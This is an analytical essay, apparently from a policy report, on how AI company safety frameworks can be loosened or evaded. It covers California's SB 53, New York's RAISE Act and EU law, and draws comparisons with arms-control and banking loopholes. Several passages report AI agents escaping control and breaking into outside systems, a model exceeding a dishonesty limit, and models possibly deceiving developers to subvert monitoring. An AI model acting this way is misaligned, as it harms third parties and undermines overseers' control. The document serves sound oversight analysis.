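Companies should revise their frameworks as they learn, and some good revisions will loosen the requirements. Five questions help distinguish these from revisions that mainly spare the company a burden.

1. Does the company give a reason for this particular change? Anthropic explained the six-month interval, but did not explain why it dropped nuclear weapons.
2. Would a smaller change have solved the problem? A short grace period would have covered the late tests.
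3. Was a known model about to meet the old clause? The answer matters most when the company already had the model in testing, as Anthropic surely did eight days before it released Opus 4.
4. What replaces the old duty, and can outsiders check it? Risk Reports are a substantial replacement for some of what version 3.0 removed. When OpenAI stopped rating persuasion, it offered no published measurement in return.
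5. Did outsiders hear about the change early enough to object? For the revisions discussed here, there is no sign that they did.

These questions are easier to answer when a company keeps a good record of its earlier commitments. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original wording of each goal that the company has completed or significantly changed. One goal was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that was at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. The archive shows the target date, 1 January 2027, and Anthropic's "moderate confidence" of success. Readers can therefore see that Anthropic reported finishing about three months early and did not lower the goal to do so.

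On these questions, the change to a longer testing interval was mostly learning, although Anthropic went further than it needed to. Version 2.2 looks like loosening, because it narrowed a standard just before a model had to meet it and added nothing to replace what was removed. Version 3.0 is harder to classify. Anthropic gave serious reasons for it and added reports that outsiders have used to criticise the company, but it also removed what would have been its most burdensome promise before anyone could see whether it would keep that promise.

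## Testing what happens when a framework is broken

In August 2025, xAI released a programming model that exceeded the company's own limit on dishonesty. California had no law at the time requiring AI companies to follow their frameworks, but it has had one since January 2026. Readers now have to ask, for each promise, whether breaking it has legal consequences and whether anyone could prove the breach.

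### Tracing a breach

The reader takes a promise from the commitment table, imagines that the company has broken it, and asks who would notice, who could complain, who could punish the company, and what the company could say in its defence. The three breaches below are invented.

| Breach | Who would notice | Who could complain | Who could punish | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI publishes a changelog for its Frontier Governance Framework after 45 days instead of 30 | Anyone with dated copies | Anyone | California's Attorney General | The change was not material |
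| Anthropic shows an unredacted Risk Report to 20 employees instead of 200 | Some employees | Those employees | Probably only Anthropic's own leadership | The promise is in a voluntary policy |
| A company rates a model below a threshold after tests it knows to be weak | A few safety staff | Those staff | The Attorney General, if someone tells the office | The framework let the company choose the tests |

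The third breach matters most for safety. It is also the hardest to punish, because the people who know about it work for the company and the company may not have violated the text of its framework.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 (unofficial copy in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025) applies mainly to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Each must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

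A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

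The legislature excluded information that is already public in much the same form, but only if it comes from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model). A company therefore can't claim this exclusion by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives the same answers. But the company still writes its own thresholds, and it could write them to take into account what rivals' models already provide.

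| Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Review the framework | At least once a year |
| Publish a materially changed framework, with a justification | Within 30 days |
| Publish a report on a new model, with summaries of its risk assessments | By the time of deployment |
| Send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets |
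| Report a critical safety incident to the state | Within 15 days of discovering it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

A company has 30 days after changing its framework to publish the new version, so it could loosen the framework, release a model under the new text, and publish that text afterwards. Anthropic's promise to publish changes by the day they take effect is stricter. The deployment report requirement also has a gap. "Deploy" means making a model available to a third party, so a company doesn't have to publish a report for a model it uses only internally.

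The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow enough that the best-known loss of control over AI agents so far, their break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, may not have been reportable. Three of the definition's four categories require death, bodily injury or harm on the catastrophic scale, and the break-in caused none of these as far as anyone has reported. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, if it does so outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI was testing hacking skill, not deception, so the exclusion for tests might not apply. But OpenAI could still argue that the agents hadn't deceived it, or that the risk hadn't materially increased.

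### Penalties and defences

The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million. Only the Attorney General can sue for it. The maximum is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company the rules cover, which has revenue just over $500 million, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. The legislature did not explain how to count violations, so a safeguard missing from three models for 60 days could count as one violation, three, or 180.

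SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, about how a developer manages it, or about a large developer's compliance with its framework. A company has a defence if its statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

That defence covers statements but not conduct, which matters for the February dispute over whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI disclosed its reading of the clause in the system card and explained why it thought the wording was ambiguous. If a court rejected that reading, OpenAI would still have a fair defence against a charge of misleading the public. It would have no such defence against a charge of failing to follow its framework, so it would have to win the argument about what the clause meant. The legislature told courts to read SB 53 liberally in line with its purposes,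 but gave them no rule for reading a company's framework.

### The reward for vaguer promises

Suppose two companies have filters that stop 95 percent of dangerous requests, and a faulty update lowers both to 85 percent for a month. Company A promised in its framework to stop at least 90 percent. Company B promised "appropriate" filters. A has broken its framework and could owe up to $1 million, while B can argue that 85 percent was appropriate. Both companies gave the public the same protection, but A more clearly risks a penalty because its promise was precise. A's lawyers would probably suggest B's wording for the next revision, and SB 53 allows the change as long as A publishes the new text with a justification.

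Some of what companies have done since the law passed fits this incentive. Anthropic keeps its more detailed promises in a policy it describes as voluntary. xAI dropped its numerical limits in June 2026, five months after SB 53 took effect. But no public evidence shows that xAI did this because of the law, and several companies wrote vague frameworks long before any law applied to them.

The ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk, wherever it says it. If Anthropic falsely announced that 200 employees had seen a Risk Report, the announcement could break the law even though the underlying promise is voluntary.

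The definition of a framework is also broad. It covers "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy fits that description about as well as the document Anthropic wrote for regulators. An Attorney General could argue that Anthropic has to comply with both. Anthropic would answer that the law requires "a" framework and that it has said which document that is. I expect a court would find Anthropic's answer more natural, but the Attorney General's argument isn't frivolous.

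SB 53 limits vagueness mainly by listing ten topics that every framework must cover, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of unreleased model weights, and risks from internal use. The reader can test how strong this limit is by drafting the vaguest framework that would still comply. The company only has to describe how it "approaches" each topic, so "we decide case by case whether outside experts should assess a model" probably satisfies the requirement on outside assessment. The list does stop a company from leaving out internal use. A stronger minimum would require a measurable threshold for each risk and a stated consequence for crossing it.

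### New York and the European Union

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) describes the original as prohibiting deployments that pose risks of critical harm. The amended text does not contain that ban, which would have applied whatever a company had written in its framework.

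What remains is close to California's law, and the differences are mostly improvements.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator can enforce | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Since August 2026 |
| Standard for the framework | How the company "approaches" ten topics | "In detail" how it "handles" the same ten | Signatories of the Code of Practice set measurable risk tiers |
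| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General, with a new office for filings and rules | European Commission |

New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also fixes a reporting trigger that depended on the developer's own assessment. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of either determining that one has occurred or learning enough to support a reasonable belief that one has, so it can't delay the deadline by putting off its own conclusion. The new office in the state's Department of Financial Services must agree to any alternative schedule for reporting internal risks. It can also write rules, which could define "in detail." But New York kept California's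 narrow definition of an incident.

The EU's AI Act requires companies that build the most powerful models to assess and limit the dangers, and the Commission can now restrict a model's access to the market as well as fine its provider. Companies can show compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice. The code requires measurable tiers, which makes a promise of "appropriate" safeguards harder to defend, but each company still chooses where its tiers lie and can set them leniently.

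The month before SB 53 became law, OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat developers as compliant once they signed the EU code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. Read literally, the proposal would have treated a company as compliant even if it ignored what it had signed. The legislature accepted only a narrow version, in which designated federal rules can replace California's incident reporting and a company that fails to meet those rules violates SB 53.

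### California's suit against OpenAI

The Midas Project could publicise its February accusation against OpenAI but could not seek penalties under SB 53, which does not oblige the Attorney General to answer such complaints. Attorney General Rob Bonta's suit, filed on 16 November 2026, centres on the July break-in instead. It followed a formal investigation in which Bonta served a subpoena on 30 September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

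The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance provision, but not SB 53. A breach of SB 53 could still matter, because the Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled people by assuring them that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, when it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". A company that had promised less would be harder to accuse of deception, so this claim gives companies a reason to write vaguely. The nuisance claim gives them less reason to do so, because it concerns the danger that OpenAI's testing allegedly created for the public, and softer wording in a framework would be little help against it.

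Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is seeking court orders, restitution, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. The total penalty would depend on what counts as a violation. It would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500) if a court counted 80 incidents, and $5 billion if it counted a million misled customers.

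The complaint alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed 27 incidents but admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. If that is right, an outsider relying on published documents would have missed about two-thirds of the incidents. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of withholding details of the full set. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem every major lab had identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports published since July. The court has not yet tested either side's account.

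In November four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies under the same law in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They ask for court orders, not penalties. Private plaintiffs generally have to show that they lost money or property themselves, which may be difficult for groups worried mainly about future catastrophes.

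### The EU investigations and the research exemption

The EU's AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, after agents from both companies got into outside organisations' systems. Both had already volunteered documents, but the office found them insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Stanciuc (2026) reported on 6 December that formal investigations could open that month (*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*), but the decision could slip into January (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*).

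Some lawyers think the AI Act doesn't cover these incidents. As adopted in 2024, it exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. The exemption seems to apply to most of the activity in the July break-in, which came from an unreleased research model in a test.

There are three answers to this defence. First, some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling. Second, the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents attacked real companies, although OpenAI had not meant the testing to reach them. Third, the Act requires developers of the most powerful models to address risks arising from development, which would mean little if everything before release were exempt. The exemption is therefore a weak defence for Sol and a more serious one for the research model. If it succeeds for the research model,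 European law will have much the same gap for internal models as OpenAI's framework.

### Staff reports and yearly reviews

Many breaches would be visible only to employees, so whether anyone else finds out depends on their legal protection. Under SB 53, a developer may not punish a "covered employee" for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. If the employee shows that the report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who made the report monthly updates, and share reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any who are accused.

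The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed that a safety filter was off might not qualify, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The new protection probably also excludes staff of outside vendors, like the contractors who used Anthropic's models without biological filters, and leaks to journalists or watchdog groups. New York's act has no whistleblower section.

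The public may learn little even when staff do report. California exempts incident reports and employee reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027.

The yearly outside review that Anthropic promises covers only procedure. The reviewer can check whether the company published a Risk Report on time, obtained the right approvals and told the board about breaches. The reviewer does not have to assess whether the thresholds are sensible, the tests are strong enough or the conclusions are correct. In February 2026, a procedural reviewer could have confirmed that Anthropic had published its first Risk Report as promised, without learning that the filters on its contractor platforms had been off for nine months.

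## Loopholes in arms control treaties

Company safety frameworks are only about three years old, so few of their loopholes have had time to cause visible effects. Arms control treaties have a century of history, and governments have released much of their secret correspondence about them. Readers can therefore trace a loophole from its drafting to the weapon it allowed, and then to the fix.

### Aircraft carriers under 10,000 tons

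In 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy agreed in Washington to limit their navies. Their treaty allowed Japan 81,000 tons of aircraft carriers in total. It defined an aircraft carrier as a warship "in excess of 10,000 tons" built exclusively to carry aircraft (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922). A 9,000-ton ship built to carry aircraft fell outside this definition, so it did not count towards Japan's limit. Other articles limited such a ship to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but no article limited how many a country could build.

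In November 1929, Japan began building the *Ryūjō*, an aircraft carrier with a planned weight of about 7,900 tons, light enough to be exempt from the Washington Naval Treaty's limit on total carrier tonnage. Ten such ships would have added 79,000 tons, nearly doubling Japan's allowance without breaking the treaty. Japan completed only one because the powers closed the loophole in London five months later. Their new definition of an aircraft carrier, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, covered any surface warship built to carry aircraft, "whatever its displacement".

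Designing the *Ryūjō* to fall outside the 1922 definition of an aircraft carrier made it a worse ship. The designers saved weight with a light hull and no armour. The navy then doubled the number of aircraft it wanted aboard, so the builders added a second hangar on top of the first. The ship was top-heavy and went back to the shipyard within a year or so of entering service. After its refits it displaced about 10,400 tons, which would have made it an aircraft carrier even under the 1922 definition. An AI model can similarly score just below a threshold when tested and later improve enough to cross it.

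The London definition still covered only ships with the "exclusive purpose" of carrying aircraft. The 1936 *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (NavWeaps) widened this to ships "designed or adapted primarily" for that purpose, but Japan did not sign it. Japan had begun building a submarine support ship, the *Taigei*, in 1933, and converted it into a carrier in 1942. It is hard to write a definition that covers such a ship before its owner converts it.

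### Heavy missiles without a definition

The SALT I Interim Agreement of 1972 froze the number of American and Soviet launchers for long-range land-based missiles. Article II barred both countries from converting launchers for "light" missiles into launchers for "heavy" ones. According to Aerospace Corporation (2021), the ban was meant to stop the Soviet Union from replacing older missiles with ones like the SS-9, its largest.

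The agreement did not define a "heavy" missile, because the Soviet delegation rejected every definition that contained a number. According to NTI's *SALT I Interim Agreement*, the Americans instead stated for the record that they would treat a missile as heavy if its volume was "significantly greater" than that of the largest light missile then in service. They added that they expected the Soviet side to "give due account" to this.

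By early 1975 the Soviet Union was deploying the SS-19, which had about 50 percent more volume than the light SS-11. A Pentagon paper in *SALT Compliance*, attached to a White House memo by Connor (1976), acknowledged that there had been "no Soviet violations" of Article II. When the United States complained anyway, the Soviets answered that the agreement limited launchers, not missiles, and that the two sides had settled the matter in 1972. They were right about the text. The American statement showed what the United States wanted, and the Soviet delegation had made its disagreement clear at the time. Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* more harshly argued that the Soviets had resisted precise terms on weapons they were about to test.

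The two sides did agree that modernization could increase the dimensions of silos, the underground launchers, by no more than 10 to 15 percent. But a silo 15 percent wider and deeper has 52 percent more volume (1.15 × 1.15 × 1.15 = 1.52), about the same increase as from the SS-11 to the SS-19.

SALT II, signed in 1979, fixed both clauses. Its text, in FAS's *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), limits the growth in a silo's volume to 32 percent, the increase from making it 15 percent wider but no deeper. It also measures growth from the silo's "original" size, which is its size in May 1972 or, if later, when it entered service. A country therefore could not add 15 percent, call the result the present size, and add another 15 percent. xAI's comparison of each new model with the current frontier has no such fixed starting point.

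SALT II defined a heavy missile as one with a greater launch weight or payload than the heaviest light missile either side had deployed when they signed. That missile was the SS-19, so the treaty didn't count it as heavy, even though it was the missile that had made a definition necessary. The United States had itself proposed this threshold in 1975, after deployment of the SS-19 had begun. The Senate never ratified SALT II, although both governments said they would observe it.

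Anthropic partly loosened its biological threshold, which may have kept its own models below it. This is somewhat similar to SALT II's definition, but that definition at least stopped missiles from growing further.

### Agreed Statement D

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. Article V bars each side from developing, testing or deploying ABM systems that are "sea-based, air-based, space-based, or mobile land-based" (University of Minnesota Human Rights Library copy). The two sides also accepted Agreed Statement D, quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *ABM Treaty excerpts* (1985). Under this statement, if anyone created systems "based on other physical principles", such as lasers, specific limits on them "would be subject to discussion".

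Under the traditional reading of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, Article V bans all space-based systems, whatever their technology, and Agreed Statement D covers systems based on newer technologies at fixed sites on land. In 1985 the Reagan administration adopted a broader reading, in which "ABM systems" in Article V meant only the types of interceptors, launchers and radars in use in 1972. Space lasers would then fall under Statement D alone, so the United States could develop and test them but would have to discuss them with the Soviets before deployment.

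The administration found this reading while planning the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's missile defence programme. McFarlane (1985) wrote to Reagan in the memo *Meeting with the National Security Planning Group* that it "came to light" as officials searched the treaty and the negotiating record for the programme's boundaries. They were reading the treaty adversarially for a party bound by it.

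In the White House's *The ABM Treaty and the SDI Program* (1985), Reagan called the broader reading of the treaty "fully justified" but initially kept the programme within the narrower one, as Nitze (1985), his arms control adviser, had recommended. Under that restriction, one test planned as an interception was "redesigned to miss", Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger complained in the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*. Engineers could presumably still learn a lot from a near miss, so even the narrower reading left room for creative compliance.

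Senators objected to the new reading of the ABM Treaty because the Senate had approved the treaty based on an earlier explanation. Senator Sam Nunn rejected the new reading in a series of reports in 1987. The Los Angeles Times article *ABM Review Wrong on All Counts, Nunn Says* reports that Abraham Sofaer, the State Department lawyer mainly responsible for the new reading, conceded that his study of the ratification record was "incomplete". Nunn conceded that the negotiating record contained "some ambiguities".

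The best argument for the broad reading of the ABM Treaty was that the Soviets had never accepted the narrow one. Senator Pete Wilson, who had spent six hours with the secret record, said American negotiators "tried to get but failed to get" the narrow reading, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Assails Administration on ABM Policy*. If he was right, the United States was binding itself to a rule the Soviets had refused. But Article V contains no exception for new technology, and a clause that promises discussion is an odd place to put such a large exception. The narrow reading seems better, though not by as much as Nunn claimed.

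The Senate voted 58–38 against paying for tests that the existing reading of the ABM Treaty did not allow (Northern Star's *Report opposes treaty reinterpretation to allow for expanded ‘Star Wars’ testing*). When it approved a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 1988, it added a condition that the United States would interpret the text as the president and Senate had both understood it at ratification (Los Angeles Times' *Senate Clears Last Big Hurdle on INF Treaty*). The Clinton administration returned to the narrow reading of the ABM Treaty in July 1993 (Malamud, 1993, *U.S. to Adhere to "Narrow" ABM Interpretation*).

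The United States handled another gap in the treaty differently. The treaty limited ABM systems but not defences against shorter-range missiles, and it did not draw a precise line between the two. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* explains that the United States wanted to build advanced defences close to this unclear boundary, so it negotiated a precise line with Russia.

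OpenAI's February 2026 explanation of "in conjunction with" resembles the 1985 episode. Each reading had some support in the text, and each appeared when a programme stood to benefit. But OpenAI released its model under the looser reading the same day it explained that reading, whereas Reagan held back from acting on his, and Congress could refuse to pay for the tests. OpenAI's framework didn't need approval from any outside body, so no such body can hold the company to the meaning it understood when it gave approval.

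### Bombers that count as one warhead

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads. It counted each warhead on a missile, but it counted each bomber as one warhead, even though an American B-52 can carry up to 20 nuclear cruise missiles.

Suppose a country has 60 bombers and uses the rest of its allowance, 1,490 warheads, on missiles.

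| Weapons per bomber | Bomber weapons | Counted total | Deliverable total | Excess over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 1,550 | 1,550 | None |
| 8 | 480 | 1,550 | 1,970 | 27% |
| 16 | 960 | 1,550 | 2,450 | 58% |
| 20 | 1,200 | 1,550 | 2,690 | 74% |

New START capped deployed missiles and bombers together at 700 and counted each bomber as one warhead. A country with no missiles could therefore have deployed 700 bombers carrying 14,000 weapons and declared 700 warheads. No country came close to doing this, since such a fleet would be ruinously expensive and impossible to hide.

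Both governments understood the rule when they signed. Neither normally kept nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers, so a count of loaded weapons would often have been zero. Bombers also take hours to reach a target and can turn back, which makes them less suitable for a surprise attack. The counting rule worked fairly well if the limit was meant to make a surprise attack less tempting, but it was a large loophole if the limit was meant to cap the number of usable weapons. The 1991 START treaty had a stricter rule, which counted most American cruise-missile bombers as ten warheads each.

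Inspections could not close this loophole. New START included annexes on inspections and notifications (US Senate, 2010), but even a perfect inspection would only have confirmed that there were 60 bombers. The United States and Russia never fixed the rule, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

New START counted each deployed heavy bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry. AI companies have a similar counting problem because they rate models one at a time, although agents can do more together than alone, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. A framework that tests one copy of a model but lets the company run a thousand can miss what those copies could do together.

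### How treaty analysts check a text

Treaty analysts first sort the statements accompanying a text by who accepted them. SALT I had three kinds. Both delegations initialled the agreed statements. In a common understanding, one delegation made a statement and the other confirmed it, as with the 10 to 15 percent limit for silos. A unilateral statement, such as the American definition of a heavy missile, did not bind the other side. In another unilateral statement, the Soviets claimed a right to more missile submarines if America's NATO allies built more. This would have worked much like a competitor clause in an AI safety framework, but the United States rejected it.

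Company blog posts and staff remarks about a framework are also unilateral, but they come from the party the framework is supposed to bind. They are therefore better evidence of what the company promised than the American statement was of what the Soviets promised.

Negotiating records help interpret a treaty when they show that one side refused a proposal, as the Soviets did when asked to define "heavy". Long, secret records are less useful. Both camps in the ABM dispute relied on the negotiating record, and a senator wrote in The New York Review of Books that this had "resolved nothing". For AI safety frameworks, the equivalent records are drafts and internal comments, which outsiders rarely see.

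The ABM Treaty created the Standing Consultative Commission, where American and Soviet officials could raise questions about compliance and about "situations which may be considered ambiguous". That wording let a government question an activity without alleging a violation. In February 1975, for example, the Americans asked whether the Soviets were using an air-defence radar to track long-range missiles, which could have been a step towards a forbidden defence. The Soviets denied any forbidden testing. The Americans detected no such activity after that month, however, and in April said they were willing to close the matter.

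The commission met in private. Its American commissioner, Robert Buchheim, argued in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) that privacy made the exchanges candid, though he admitted that it conflicted with the American preference for openness. The commission also depended on both governments wanting to use it. Everard's *Arms Control Discourse* finds that the Reagan administration heavily downplayed the commission in its first term.

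**Independent verification** means each side can check the other's compliance without relying on its word. Under SALT I, each side relied on its own "national technical means", chiefly satellites, and neither could interfere with the other's means or deliberately hide things from them. That helps explain why negotiators limited silos, which a satellite can photograph, more precisely than the missiles inside.

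SALT II used two rules that would transfer well to AI. Under the first, if a country had tested a type of launcher with multiple-warhead missiles, every launcher of that type counted as a multiple-warhead launcher, even if it held a single-warhead missile. OpenAI's footnote on fine-tuned models starts from the opposite presumption. The second rule covered aircraft that would normally count as heavy bombers. A country that wanted to exempt one had to supply the evidence, by giving it visible features showing that it could not do a bomber's job. The Soviet Union had six months after the treaty took effect to do this for 31 tankers.

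**Breakout analysis** estimates how far a party could go before violating a treaty's text, how quickly it could then go further, and how much warning others would have. In 1973 the Soviets started building new silos, which SALT I would have forbidden if they were for missiles. The Soviets said they were launch-control centres. American analysts came to agree, but the Americans still worried because they could find no feature that would prevent the silos from being converted to hold missiles. According to the Pentagon paper in Connor, about 150 such silos could eventually exist. That would have given the Soviets a reserve equal to about 9 percent of their estimated 1,618 launchers, and the reserve would have been legal until they put missiles in it.

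The two sides wrote the same idea into a 1974 protocol, which required old launchers to be dismantled so that returning one to use would not take substantially less time than building a new one. The drafters cared more about how soon a launcher could return to service than about whether it was technically out of service.

The same questions apply to a safety framework. Outsiders who waited for OpenAI to designate Astra as Critical had two days' warning before its release, while those who noticed the company's earlier statement that it could not rule out Critical had 27 days. Neither period is long enough for a regulator or an outside tester to check the safeguards properly unless they already have access.

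### Banning by purpose

The conventions on biological and chemical weapons avoid the *Ryūjō* problem by banning things according to their purpose, a rule lawyers call the general-purpose criterion. Under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, a country may not develop or keep biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 covers any toxic chemical unless it is meant for a permitted purpose and the type and amount fit that purpose.

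A weapons programme could evade a ban on listed germs by engineering a new one, but the general purpose criterion, which bans agents by their intended use, covers the new germ from the day it exists. The Chemical Weapons Convention also has lists, which determine what governments must declare and inspectors must check. Its members added the Novichok nerve agents to those lists only in 2019, but using them to attack people in Salisbury in 2018 already breached the convention.

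The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine producer. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. A December 1985 report quoted in the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 260* lists the convention among the agreements the Soviet Union had violated, but Russia did not admit the programme until 1992.

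The Soviet biological weapons programme plainly broke the Biological Weapons Convention rather than exploiting a loophole in it, but the convention gave nobody a right to inspect. A country could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Whether work is banned also depends on its purpose, which satellites cannot photograph, and a vaccine factory uses much of the same equipment as a weapons factory. By contrast, American satellites found the huge radar at Krasnoyarsk, which broke the ABM Treaty, and the Soviets admitted the breach in 1989.

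Hiding a programme on the Soviet scale from inspectors would have been much harder than hiding it from satellites, though inspections might not have caught everything. The United States rejected a draft verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001, arguing that cheats could evade it and that it would expose commercial secrets.

Anthropic must explain in each Risk Report why the benefits of its models justify the risks. This duty is partly a purpose-based rule. It covers catastrophic risk in general, so it could in principle apply to a danger that Anthropic's thresholds leave out. But Anthropic makes the judgement itself, and usually no outsider has to see the evidence. Like a broad ban without inspection, the duty therefore protects people only to the extent that Anthropic is honest and competent.

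### Leaving a treaty

Most arms control treaties let members leave. Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a country withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. The country must give the other members and the Security Council three months' notice and explain the events.

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and gave notice of withdrawal on 12 March 1993, after inspectors asked to see sites it wanted to keep closed. It suspended the notice on 11 June, a day before it would have taken effect. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the next day, arguing that only one day of the old notice remained. Article X has no provision for suspending a notice and restarting it ten years later, and the other members have never formally agreed on whether the withdrawal was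 valid. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

How North Korea counted its notice period mattered less than the reactor and plutonium extraction plant it had built while it was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It had also broken its inspection obligations. By the time it left, it had done most of the work needed to build a bomb, and three months' notice would have given other countries little chance to stop it.

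| Text | Notice before a party is free | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | At least two years | None |
| SALT I Interim Agreement | Six months | The extraordinary events |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Three months | The extraordinary events |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | None; publication by the day a change takes effect | A log of changes |
| California's SB 53 | None; publication up to 30 days afterwards | A justification |

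Another disadvantage of leaving the Washington treaty was that one country's withdrawal ended it for every country. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and from 1937 its rivals could build warships as freely as Japan could. A company that weakens its framework frees its rivals only to the extent that their own frameworks contain competitor clauses.

### What carries over to company frameworks

In the treaty cases, problems arose from words that negotiators had disputed or left for later, such as "heavy" and "other physical principles". Readers of safety frameworks should be just as suspicious of "large-scale" and "acceptable". When one gap was closed, parties used another, as Japan did in turning from small carriers to convertible ships, so a reader should test a proposed repair as hard as the original clause. Late repairs also tend to allow whatever a party has already built, which is another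 reason to question unclear thresholds early.

The comparison fails on monitoring and retaliation. Each treaty had an opposing party that could watch for breaches with its own satellites, spies and analysts, and respond to them by building more weapons. Anthropic's rivals have no comparable way to monitor it and little reason to punish it for cutting corners on safety. They might cut the same corners instead. METR, the European Commission and California's Attorney General provide some outside scrutiny, but METR sees only what companies agree to show it, and the other two mostly act after something has gone wrong.

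Both sides of a treaty also have to agree on its text. The Soviets could hold the Americans to a treaty that lacked a definition because both had signed it that way, and neither could add one later on its own. A company writes its framework alone and can change it without anyone's consent. An ambiguity in a framework counts against the company more than an ambiguity in a treaty counts against either side, because no other party prevented the company from being clear.

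Sole authorship has one advantage, which is that a company can close a loophole in an afternoon if it wants to. Treaty parties took eight years to close the carrier gap and seven to define a heavy missile, and the treaty containing that definition never came into force.

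## Loopholes in bank regulation

Large banks, like AI developers, measure many of their own risks, and the results help determine which precautions they must take. Banks have done this under government supervision for decades, so economists can compare the risks banks reported with what happened to their loans and trades.

### How risk weights set a bank's capital

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that belongs to its shareholders and is not borrowed from depositors or others. Suppose a bank lends a company $100 million, using $8 million of capital and $92 million of deposits. If the company repays only $95 million, the shareholders bear the whole loss. If it repays only $90 million, the loss exceeds the capital by $2 million, and depositors or the government must cover the rest. Because others bear the losses that exceed a bank's capital, banks tend to want less capital than is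 good for everyone else.

An international committee that meets in Basel sets minimum standards. Its first accord, Basel I (1988), required capital of at least 8 percent of a bank's risk-weighted assets. Loans to companies had a risk weight of 100 percent, so $100 million of them needed $8 million of capital. Home mortgages had a weight of 50 percent, so $100 million of them needed $4 million. Loans to the governments of rich countries had a weight of zero and needed no capital.

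### Credit lines of 364 days

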